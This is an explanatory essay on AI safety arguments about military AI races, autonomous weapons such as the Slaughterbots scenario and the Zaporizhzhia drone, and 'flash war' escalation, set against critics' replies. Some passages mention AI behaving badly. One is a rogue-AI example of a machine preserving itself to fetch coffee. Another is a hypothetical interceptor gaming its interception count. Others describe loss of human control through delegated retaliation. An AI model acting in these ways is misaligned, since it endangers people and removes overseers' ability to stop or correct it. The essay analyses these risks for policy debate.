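# AI safety writers on military AI racing and flash war

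## The writers, their argument and the terms it uses

Military AI is software that armed forces use to steer vehicles, pick out targets, plan operations and fire weapons. AI safety is a field of research and advocacy concerned with large-scale harm from AI systems, and some of its writers think military AI could lead to catastrophe. A *military AI race* is competition in which each state adopts military AI faster than it thinks safe because it fears that its rivals will. A *flash war* is a conflict that starts or grows because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. These writers argue that the race would put the automated systems in place, and that a flash war could then follow even if no government wanted one.

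### Who makes the argument

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave the argument its standard form in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. All three were affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher. They wrote the paper for a wide audience, using invented stories and a simplified style. They asked what could go wrong, and warned that some of the catastrophes they describe are more likely than others and that some cannot both happen.

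The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The public knows it best for the *Slaughterbots* films, about swarms of small killer drones. Aguirre made the institute's case in a 2020 post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He addressed it to effective altruists, people who try to put money and effort where they do the most good, because he had the impression that many of them doubted the issue mattered much. He argued that the weapons themselves are dangerous, and that negotiating limits on them would give states practice for the harder job of governing artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities.

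Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, worked with the institute on the first film and appears at the end of it. Much of his other work concerns how people could keep control of machines more capable than they are.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He is now vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hendrycks and colleagues cite his book *Army of None* (2018) for their definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a podcast, he described the pressure for speed and the danger of a flash war much as they do. But he disputed the first *Slaughterbots* film in print soon after it came out, and he thinks that armed forces have real choices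 about how they automate.

### The terms, tried out on a ship

A warship's missile defence is a good test of the vocabulary because it is old and almost nobody objects to it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. When missiles may come from several directions too quickly for anyone to respond, the crew of a US Navy warship can switch on an automatic mode that detects the threats and shoots them down. Aguirre knew of nobody who had called for a ban on such defences.

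An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that selects and attacks a target without a person deciding on that target. The ship in automatic mode qualifies because the crew chose to switch the system on but did not choose the particular missile to attack. The Pentagon similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The full wording, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a stop button can still count as autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues define *lethal* autonomous weapons more narrowly, as weapons that can identify, target and kill without human intervention. Read strictly, that definition excludes the ship, because its targets are missiles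 with no people on board. People who disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist may be using different definitions.

Landmines are a hard case for the definition. Soldiers lay a mine, arm it and leave, and months later it kills someone whom nobody chose as a target. In Gulf News' *Autonomous Weapons and AI* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls an anti-personnel mine an autonomous weapon in this sense. One could object that a mine doesn't "select" its victim, because its pressure plate responds to weight, whether that of a soldier, a child or a cow. But the ship's system also responds to sensor readings that satisfy a rule somebody wrote. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that seeks out and destroys enemy radars, falls between the two, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't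 Need an Overhaul* classes it as arguably autonomous. Probably no definition could fix how much processing turns a trigger into a selection. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), avoids the question by excluding mines from its scope.

The puzzle matters less to the AI safety writers than it seems to. A mine stays where soldiers put it, and two minefields cannot react to each other. Hendrycks and Aguirre worry about things the definition leaves out, such as low price, mobility, speed and the presence of an opponent's machines.

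"The loop" is the cycle that runs from spotting a target to attacking it. With a *human in the loop*, an officer on the ship must approve each interception. With a *human on the loop*, the system fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in time. A ship can go from "on" to "out" without anyone changing a setting, because a stop button that works when the target is a slow aircraft is of little use when the target is a missile a few seconds away.

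How autonomously a weapon operates depends on its users' orders as well as its engineering. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every attack. Just Security concludes that the company's customers run a potentially autonomous weapon as a *semi-autonomous* one. The Pentagon uses that term for a weapon that engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

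American policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and outside experts keep citing this non-existent rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also exempts some weapons from the high-level review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The exempt weapons include supervised systems that fire at objects to defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The wording may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Earlier that year the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models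 in fully autonomous weapons.

Other governments define these weapons differently. States have discussed them for more than a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and progress has been slow partly because they disagree about what the weapons are. In November 2026 they agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported.

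A *decision-support system* is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. On the ship, it would be a screen that ranks the incoming objects and proposes which to shoot first. Even if its advice is bad, it is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer fires. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, called the agenda in Geneva "very narrow" for leaving such software out. He pointed to the 2026 American-Israeli war against Iran, in which he said American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day (AFP, carried by Gulf News). Aguirre's post also leaves out targeting and strategy software, along with cyberweapons. Hendrycks and colleagues include both, so the two main texts differ slightly in subject.

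*Delegation* means giving an AI system authority to act that a person held before. A crew that switches on the automatic mode delegates one narrow decision for a limited time and can take it back. The term also covers much larger grants of authority, up to ordering a retaliatory strike. A crew that accepts every recommendation on the screen has formally delegated nothing, but it seems to have little or no authority left in practice.

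*Alignment*, finally, is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, call a system misaligned when it pursues different goals despite its makers' good intentions. If engineers trained the ship's system to make as many interceptions as possible, and it learned to fire at harmless objects to raise its count, it would be misaligned. If instead it mistook an airliner for a missile because of poor radar data, it would have made an ordinary mistake in pursuit of the right goal. Most of the military argument holds even if AI systems make only ordinary mistakes.

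### Where the 2023 paper places the military

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks from AI into four sources, each with its own kind of cause:

- *Malicious use* has an intentional cause: somebody wants to do harm, for instance a terrorist group that designs a pathogen with AI.
- *AI race* has a structural cause: competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or to cede control to them.
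- *Organisational risks* have an accidental cause, as in the disasters at Chernobyl and on the Challenger space shuttle.
- *Rogue AIs* have an internal cause: the system itself pursues goals against human interests.

The paper discusses the military under "AI race", ahead of competition between companies. This placement is an important part of the argument because it classes the cause as structural, meaning that it comes from people's situation and affects even decent and careful people. In the paper's story of an automated war, the officers know that a malfunction could start a conflict, and they would prefer every country to automate less. They automate anyway because they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Nobody in the story is wicked or stupid, and replacing the officers would not help. The proposed remedies are therefore meant to change the situation: agreements between states,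 preferably with verification, and a clear public position from nuclear powers that only a human will ever decide on a launch.

The military part covers lethal autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, the automation of command and retaliation, and rivals' willingness to risk extinction rather than accept defeat. The authors do not think the existence of lethal autonomous weapons is necessarily a catastrophe, but they call the weapons an "on-ramp" to other catastrophes, including accidents and a greater likelihood of war.

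Grey and Segerie classify these risks differently. They put autonomous weapons under misuse, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and treat race dynamics as an amplifier of every category of risk. Misuse fits a massacre by drone, where someone means to kill, but it is a rather poor fit for a war that nobody chose. Their own discussion of weapons soon turns to arms races and to feedback between opposing machines. The 2023 placement seems better for a war of that kind.

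### The argument in three claims

Taken together, the 2023 paper and Aguirre's post yield an argument with three parts.

1. Cheap autonomous weapons make killing scalable and war easier to start. With guns, aircraft and tanks, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people who take part in the killing. Small armed drones would break that link, since one person could direct a great many of them. Leaders who need not risk their own soldiers would also face less opposition at home.
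2. Competition for speed moves decisions from people to machines. A force that waits for human approval would lose to one that does not, so each side delegates more than it would like.
3. Automated forces facing each other can escalate before anyone can stop them. One system's error would set off a retaliation, the other side's systems would answer, and the exchange would outrun the people responsible for it, much as trading programs outran traders in the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

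These claims can be true or false separately. The first could be true with only one attacker and no race. The second could be true if two armies handed most of their decisions to machines and never fought. The third depends on the second, though, because automated forces cannot fight each other at machine speed until governments have given them the authority to fire.

The three claims apply to the ship in different ways. The first barely applies, because an interceptor that works properly destroys a missile and kills nobody. The second explains why the ship has an automatic mode, since missiles had become too fast for crews. The third concerns what might happen if two fleets met in a crisis, both in automatic mode and both permitted to shoot back at whoever had fired. That permission goes beyond anything Scharre describes, but without it the systems could only shoot down missiles and could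 not escalate very far.

### Two arguments that resemble it

Many opponents of autonomous weapons object on moral grounds. Grey and Segerie describe their position as the view that taking a human life requires human moral agency, and that leaving the decision to a machine violates human dignity whatever the results. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made this objection in August 2026, when they warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". The objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake and that only one army owned. The three claims are about consequences, and they apply to different weapons. A landmine violates the moral principle but could not start a flash war. The ship's missile defence, if permitted to return fire, could start one without violating the principle.

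The usual reply to the moral objection is that machines, which feel no fear or anger, might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. This barely weakens the three claims, because making a weapon more accurate does not make it slower. Aguirre even counts accuracy among the dangers, because people are more likely to use a weapon that can target specific people. He also calls delegating the decision to kill "a deep moral error", but his argument does not depend on that view.

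The argument also differs from the fear of an AI that turns on humanity of its own accord. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss that fear in their section on rogue AIs, where they borrow an example from Russell. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it no longer exists. In their story of automated war, by contrast, one system malfunctions, registers an attack that never took place and launches the retaliation that its owners authorised. The other side's systems then respond as their owners had set them up to do. Making each system obey its own government more faithfully might therefore not prevent the war. One could answer that a system which understood its government's wishes would hold its fire, since neither government wanted a war, but that requires much more than obedience to orders.

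Both a rogue AI and a military AI race could lead to *loss of human control*, in which people can no longer direct, stop or reverse what AI systems do. A rogue AI could cause this by seizing power, but it could also happen without any AI rebelling if militaries in a race kept delegating more to AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues add that any loss of control would be deadlier if armed forces had already given AI systems powerful weapons.

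## Slaughterbots and the claim that small autonomous weapons can kill at scale

The Future of Life Institute began its campaign in July 2015, two years before the film that made it famous, with an open letter asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who helped to publish the letter, quotes this demand in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. The ban would have covered only offensive weapons, so ships could still have used autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles. More than 20,000 people had signed the letter by late 2017, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, according to Cussins (2017) in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*.

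Russell wanted a film because he felt nobody in power understood the warning. A senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films, but Russell had a different danger in mind. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he wanted to show how such weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps, and he thought killing would scale the same way once a machine made the decision.

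In *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, a chief executive goes on stage to demonstrate a palm-sized drone with face recognition and an explosive charge that blows open a mannequin's skull. Terrorists soon get hold of the drones, and mass killings follow around the world. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and that there is little time to ban it. He presented the film in November 2017 at an event during the CCW talks in Geneva. By the end of 2018 it had more than 70 million views across several platforms, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study published by the US government.

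The sequel, *if human: kill()*, came out just before the CCW's review conference in 2021. Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) adopted the International Committee of the Red Cross's demand for a binding treaty whose central rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. That rule is narrower than the ban the 2015 letter called for, since it would not cover offensive weapons that attack tanks or fuel depots.

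### Four hundred dollars a death

In a 2020 post that gave figures for the film's scenario, Aguirre called a weapon one of mass destruction if a single person with very little support can use it to directly kill many people. He argued that such a weapon doesn't have to destroy buildings, because chemical weapons leave them standing, or kill indiscriminately, because a germ engineered to attack only people with certain genes would surely still count.

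He then supposed that a factory could make small armed drones for $100 each and that delivery would double the cost to $200. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones and costs $400, so 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. Aguirre's post compares this with tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for each nuclear warhead, plus billions for development. The attack would need 200,000 drones, which he thought could plausibly fit in a 40-foot shipping container. This is tight but possible, since such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, or a third of a litre for each drone and whatever holds and releases it.

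Aguirre offered these figures as plausible guesses about the near future, and the success rate is the easiest to challenge. A commenter, apparently Kyle Bogosian, who had already written a defence of AI weapons, argued that $100 drones flew only about 100 metres, and that those with a range of a few kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more, without an explosive charge or computer. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm would need half an hour to spread over a ten-kilometre radius, and explosions and phone alerts would warn people ahead of it. Most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and they would need to stay there only until the drones' batteries ran out.

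If one drone in twenty succeeded instead of one in two, each death would cost $4,000, and killing 100,000 people would take two million drones in ten containers. A government could still afford that, but a terrorist group probably couldn't, and the commenter thought only a state could manage even hundreds of thousands of such drones. Aguirre largely agreed. He replied that the defences would themselves be a heavy burden, and that for attacks with more than a thousand deaths, the far greater risk was a smaller state that built or bought the weapons. That danger is more believable than the one in the film.

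Killing 100,000 people would also fall far short of a global catastrophe. At Aguirre's prices, killing a billion people would take two billion drones and cost $400 billion. Alexey Turchin's paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* therefore set much stricter conditions for a global danger. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences would have to lag behind them, and armed forces would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians. Artificial general intelligence would also have to arrive late, or it would be the larger worry. Turchin thought swarms alone were unlikely to end humanity but could contribute to a collapse in a new world war. In their chapter *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk*, Matthijs Maas and colleagues similarly judged that production limits and cost would keep swarms uncompetitive with existing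 weapons of mass destruction in the near term.

### Scharre against the film

Scharre's attack on the film, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), called it effective propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He did not dispute the engineering. His quarrel was with four assumptions about people and institutions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
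- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He was scornful of the film's treatment of defences. The US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also thought no ban could keep terrorists from getting crude home-made versions, any more than governments can keep cars from people who drive them into crowds. This is consistent with his confidence about military-grade weapons, because a few converted hobby drones are very different from a factory's output.

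Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn wrote a point-by-point reply in *IEEE Spectrum*, the engineering magazine that had carried the critique. Russell had already made much of his case to Crowder. He knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. The Navy's laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive swarms would have to be in place beforehand almost everywhere someone might attack. His view of terrorists was closer to Scharre's than the film suggests. He said that anyone launching a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands. A treaty would therefore work by keeping large quantities off the market, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for substances that are fairly easy to make.

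Both men expected small attacks regardless of the law, and both thought mass attacks would depend on industrial production. They disagreed about whether any government would order that production. In his reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre acknowledged that people who agree about what is feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react. Thirteen home-made drones had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. Scharre expected larger and more autonomous attacks of this kind, eventually by swarms, but he did not expect the kind of groups behind them to cause mass destruction.

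Scharre has the stronger argument about terrorists so far. But his assumption about leakage is weaker than it looks, because some governments arm such groups on purpose. In the comments on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a 2026 post, one reader points out that Hezbollah already gets drones from Iran and would have good reason to use better ones against Israel. Another replies that terrorists like the Islamic State prefer trucks and knives for their simplicity.

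His point about defences now looks only partly right. Nets similar to the chicken wire he proposed now cover roads near the front in Ukraine. But jamming and hacking depend on a radio link, and a drone that chooses its own target can operate without one.

### Whether these weapons make war likelier

Aguirre's larger worry was war between states. An assassin who uses a programmable weapon avoids the danger, much of the risk of capture and perhaps some of the revulsion. Governments that already strike targets abroad with piloted drones might do so more readily if they expected to kill fewer bystanders. Weapons that improve as fast as software could also wipe out advantages that the major powers had spent decades building. He also thought opposing machines might escalate in ways their owners could not predict.

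Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a war meets less opposition at home when it puts no soldiers at risk. This seems plausible for democracies with a free press, but the effect probably matters less elsewhere. Russia's leaders, for example, have fought on in Ukraine despite enormous losses among their own troops.

Aguirre's calculation weighs the soldiers saved against a small added chance of nuclear war. Suppose that a war fought by people kills *D* soldiers and has a probability *p* of escalating into a nuclear war that kills *N* people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves *D* lives but raises the probability to *q*. The exchange is worth making only if

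$$D > (q - p)\,N.$$

With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, *q* can exceed *p* by at most 0.005 percentage points, so almost any increase in nuclear risk would outweigh the benefit.

For the world as a whole, he cited estimates that put the chance of nuclear war between major powers at 0.5 to 20 percent over the next few decades, with one to seven billion deaths in the first year. He then assumed that autonomous weapons raise this chance by a tenth, or 0.05 to 2 percentage points. That adds 500,000 to about 150 million expected deaths.

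He chose the 10 percent for illustration and didn't derive it in the post. The critical commenter countered that wars between or involving states killed about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives in three decades. At the bottom of Aguirre's ranges, this slightly exceeds the expected loss from a 10 percent rise in nuclear risk, and it would take a 13 percent rise to cancel the gain. At the top, a 0.05 percent rise would cancel it. The commenter thought the true values were towards the lower end. He still conceded that a 10 percent rise would outweigh the lives saved, but he didn't believe the risk would rise that much.

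The direction of the effect is uncertain too. The commenter argued that more frequent conflict need not mean more expected deaths, because an incident that kills nobody gives leaders less reason to escalate. Something like this happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people over an unmanned aircraft would be disproportionate. But an Iranian commander said that his forces had refrained from firing on a crewed American aircraft nearby. The absence of a crew apparently made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States less willing to retaliate, and it isn't obvious which effect would dominate in a worse crisis.

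Aguirre also conceded in a footnote that even if autonomous micro-drones were banned, remotely piloted ones would give the United States most of the same temptation to strike. If so, much of the lowered threshold for striking comes from removing the crew, which a treaty on autonomy would not address.

### Libya and Zaporizhzhia

By the time of the 2021 film, the institute was saying that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". The best-known case was in Libya. A UN panel of experts reported that year that forces of the Tripoli government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones to hunt retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own targets, or that one had killed anyone while doing so. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that the drone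 exists.

The evidence from Ukraine is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The *New York Times* investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian specialists believe that no person was guiding it. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The specialists examined drones of this type and found cameras and a small Nvidia computer, but no antennas for an operator's signal. They also found an unencrypted module containing terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

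An operator apparently sent the drone to that petrol station and left it to find a propane tank when it arrived. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a neighbouring building and blew up there. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The findings come from one side in the war, and the wreckage reporters photographed came from other drones, but the physical evidence seems strong.

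The strike supports the campaigners' claims that such weapons are feasible and that their parts are easy to get. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its civilian modules, which it does not sell in Russia but resellers offer widely. Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets, in Crimea, with no deaths reported so far. Choussat (2026), in the *AI Frontiers* newsletter, notes that fist-sized reconnaissance drones and semi-autonomous weapons with software that can track people are already at the front.

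It supports Aguirre's calculation much less. The module costs several hundred dollars, several times the price he gave for a whole drone, and this one missed. Russia and Ukraine have built millions of small attack drones, as the film predicted, but Meduza reports that until now machine vision has worked at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Neither country is known to have built swarms to massacre civilians.

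The reason for removing the operator also seems to differ from Russell's. He expected attackers to use autonomy when they had too many drones to pilot. Aguirre acknowledged in a footnote that the enemy might also block the signal, but he called this rare. Both sides in Ukraine constantly jam signals around the front, so even a force with plenty of pilots has a reason to use autonomous drones.

The drone was searching for propane tanks. The institute's main request in 2021 was for a treaty against weapons that target people. Such a treaty might not cover this drone, even though three people died.

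### A treaty as practice, and what Geneva produced

Aguirre also argued that a treaty on these weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence. Both problems involve racing, secrecy and systems that their owners cannot fully predict. In both, the danger comes first from incompetent systems and later from competent ones. Bodies that work on AI rules, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters to reach agreement, so states get little practice at the part that would be hardest. He thought autonomous weapons offered the easiest win because the public disliked them and few companies yet profited from them.

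His critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that agreement would stay easy. He wrote that arms companies could take up the issue, and that the more useful the weapons were in battle, the harder it would be to agree. He also asked whether anyone had learned much from the 1997 treaty against landmines about coordinating on advanced AI.

Aguirre had also posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and readers there had other doubts. One thought a rule requiring a human in the loop would achieve little if the human sat in an office pressing "confirm". He worried that a useless treaty would use up goodwill needed later for AI itself, which might well come out of science or commerce, where a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Another distrusted the campaign's viral films and strong rhetoric, which gave him no confidence that the institute had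 seriously asked whether regulation could backfire. He feared that a reputation for bad proposals would damage AI safety researchers' credibility on the questions that mattered most to them.

Aguirre replied that he did not think goodwill was in fixed supply, and that agreements tend to make further agreements easier. Armed forces will have some policy on these weapons anyway, so an agreement should be compared with the policy they would adopt on their own. He preferred the Biological Weapons Convention as a model to the landmine treaty. His reply answers the general suspicion of regulation fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the confirm button, which concerns what a treaty would say.

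The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious occasion to pursue a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Midway through, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven of them, led by no great military power and including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that the attempt failed early on 21 November after Russia objected. States settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, with talks continuing to 2028. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that states could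 not agree to negotiate a binding ban.

Russell anticipated this in 2017, when he put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even and named Russia as the most likely obstacle. The critic's prediction also looks correct, since Russia blocked the mandate a few months after its own autonomous drone killed people in Zaporizhzhia.

States that want a treaty could still negotiate one outside the CCW. Willing governments did this with the landmine ban and finished the text in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China never signed it. A similar treaty might well reduce the number of autonomous weapons, but it would be a limited rehearsal for governing advanced AI because the countries most likely to build such AI would be missing.

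## How pressure for speed could take decisions away from people

A warship's crew switches its missile defence to automatic because an incoming missile leaves no time for discussion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same pressure to spread through whole armed forces. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI speeds up combat, since it can make sense of a flood of sensor data and propose a response faster than a staff of officers.
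2. Past a certain pace, people cannot make well-informed decisions in time.
3. A force that waits for them loses to one that doesn't.
4. Each side therefore hands more decisions to AI, which speeds up combat again and adds to the pressure to hand over the rest.

The claim that waiting loses is the least secure. It is true of shooting down missiles, where a late decision is useless, but much less obviously true of opening a second front, because troops and ships take days to arrive and an hour's thought makes little difference. Even when time is short, deciding faster helps only if the speed gained matters more than the judgement lost. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recalls that Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, asked how the United States would respond if an enemy's machines made faster decisions "even if they're bad". Scharre thought that people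 and machines together made the best decisions, so a force that removed its people would decide faster but less well. AI has improved greatly since he wrote that, which probably makes removing them more tempting. He also points out that armed forces get little realistic feedback in peacetime, so they may have to guess whether the extra speed is worth it.

### Officers who would rather not

In the 2023 paper's story "Automated Warfare", officials give AI systems intelligence about their opponents and ask for plans. The plans are reliably better than people's, so the officials give the systems more influence. Then a new weapon makes surprise attacks swifter and stealthier. Commanders fear a crippling blow before they can respond, so they reluctantly let AI control more and more of the retaliation. Although they have insisted for years on a human in the loop for major decisions, and all of them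 would prefer less automation, they phase the human out because they distrust their adversaries.

The officials let the AI control retaliation because it is fast, which matters only if a rival might strike first. But they take its advice because it is good, and they would do that even without a rival. If AI's advice keeps improving, armed forces may delegate a great deal without any race, and a treaty that ended the race would not stop them.

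Hendrycks and colleagues call the officers' predicament a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each side are disastrous for both. But the officers' preference for less automation fits two different problems. Each government might hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. Distrust would then be the only obstacle, and inspections could remove it. Or each might automate even if its rival held back, to gain an advantage. An agreement would then need penalties as well as inspections. The story reads more like a case of distrust, which is the easier problem, but inspection would still be hard. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could switch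 it from one mode to the other during a crisis.

### Ten percent against ninety-nine

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue in their 2023 paper that rational leaders might knowingly risk everyone's lives. If making weapons more autonomous brought a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman armed AI, but refraining brought a 99 percent chance of losing a war, they think leaders might take the 10 percent chance. A few sentences later, however, they treat that 10 percent as the chance of human extinction. People might lose control of their weapons and survive. If half of such losses ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be 5 percent.

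Take the higher figure anyway. Let *D* be how bad the leader thinks defeat would be, and *E* how bad extinction would be. Assume that automating removes all risk of defeat, that refraining carries no risk of extinction, and that the leader wants to minimise expected harm. Automating then pays only if

$$0.10\,E < 0.99\,D,$$

which means that the leader must think extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. The assumption that automation guarantees victory is generous. If it only gives the leader an even chance of winning, provided that humanity survives, the limit falls to 5.4.

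A leader who counted every life on Earth equally would refuse, because hardly any defeat could kill a tenth of humanity. A dictator who expected to hang after a defeat might accept, since he would die either way. A government might also accept if it thought foreign rule was almost as bad as everyone dying. The paper says that people fighting a war often see it as an existential struggle, which makes such attitudes believable, but assuming that leaders hold them goes much further than assuming that leaders are rational.

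Now suppose that both sides automate, each with an independent 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The joint risk is

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19,$$

or 19 percent, and if the two forces are evenly matched neither gains an edge. With five such countries it would be 41 percent. Yet each leader could find a reason to go along. If a rival has already automated, the world already faces a 10 percent risk, and following suit adds only nine percentage points. Independence is a doubtful assumption, too. Systems with a common flaw might fail together, which would bring the joint risk closer to 10 percent, while systems that provoked each other could push it above 19. All these sums are illustrations. Hendrycks and colleagues made up the 10 and the 99 to show how such a choice could arise, and nobody has measured either.

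Hendrycks returned to the wager in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They wrote that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They contrasted this with a limit of three in a million, associated with Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project, for the chance that an atomic bomb would set off a runaway reaction and destroy the world. The comparison partly counts against the wager, because Compton was also in a race, against Nazi Germany. But nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control over AI, as physicists could for the risk that worried Compton, so an official who wants to go ahead can always believe a low estimate.

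### Whether there is a race

Scharre denies that countries are in an AI arms race. He uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which rivals' military spending must grow by more than 10 percent a year, instead of the usual 4 or 5. AI spending was far too small to meet this definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre also points out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that countries compete mainly to adopt it.

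The spending figure is now old, but we would not learn much from a newer one. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that states will adopt military AI faster than they think safe, and states could do that on a small budget. A navy that already owns automatic weapons, for example, can give them more authority at almost no cost. Scharre largely agrees about this danger. He calls the situation a *security dilemma*, in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make others less safe, and he thinks it could produce an "arms race in speed" that leaves people with less control over force.

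He also distinguishes the pace of battle, on which the four steps depend, from the pace at which armed forces bring new systems into service, where they may be tempted to skimp on testing. His best example of the second is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline. Ending international competition would not remove such deadlines.

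Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. Their doubt is reasonable for superintelligence but applies less to drones and targeting software, which a country can rush into service without trying to build superintelligence.

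Commanders have their own reasons for caution. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that states will act against their obvious interests. Armed forces want weapons that work and, above all, control of the most destructive ones. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. The American military's difficulty in validating AI is already a major obstacle to adopting it. Although faster attacks leave people less time to decide, faster sensing could help them decide for themselves, because software that spotted a missile launch sooner would leave more minutes to think before impact. The four steps overlook this possibility.

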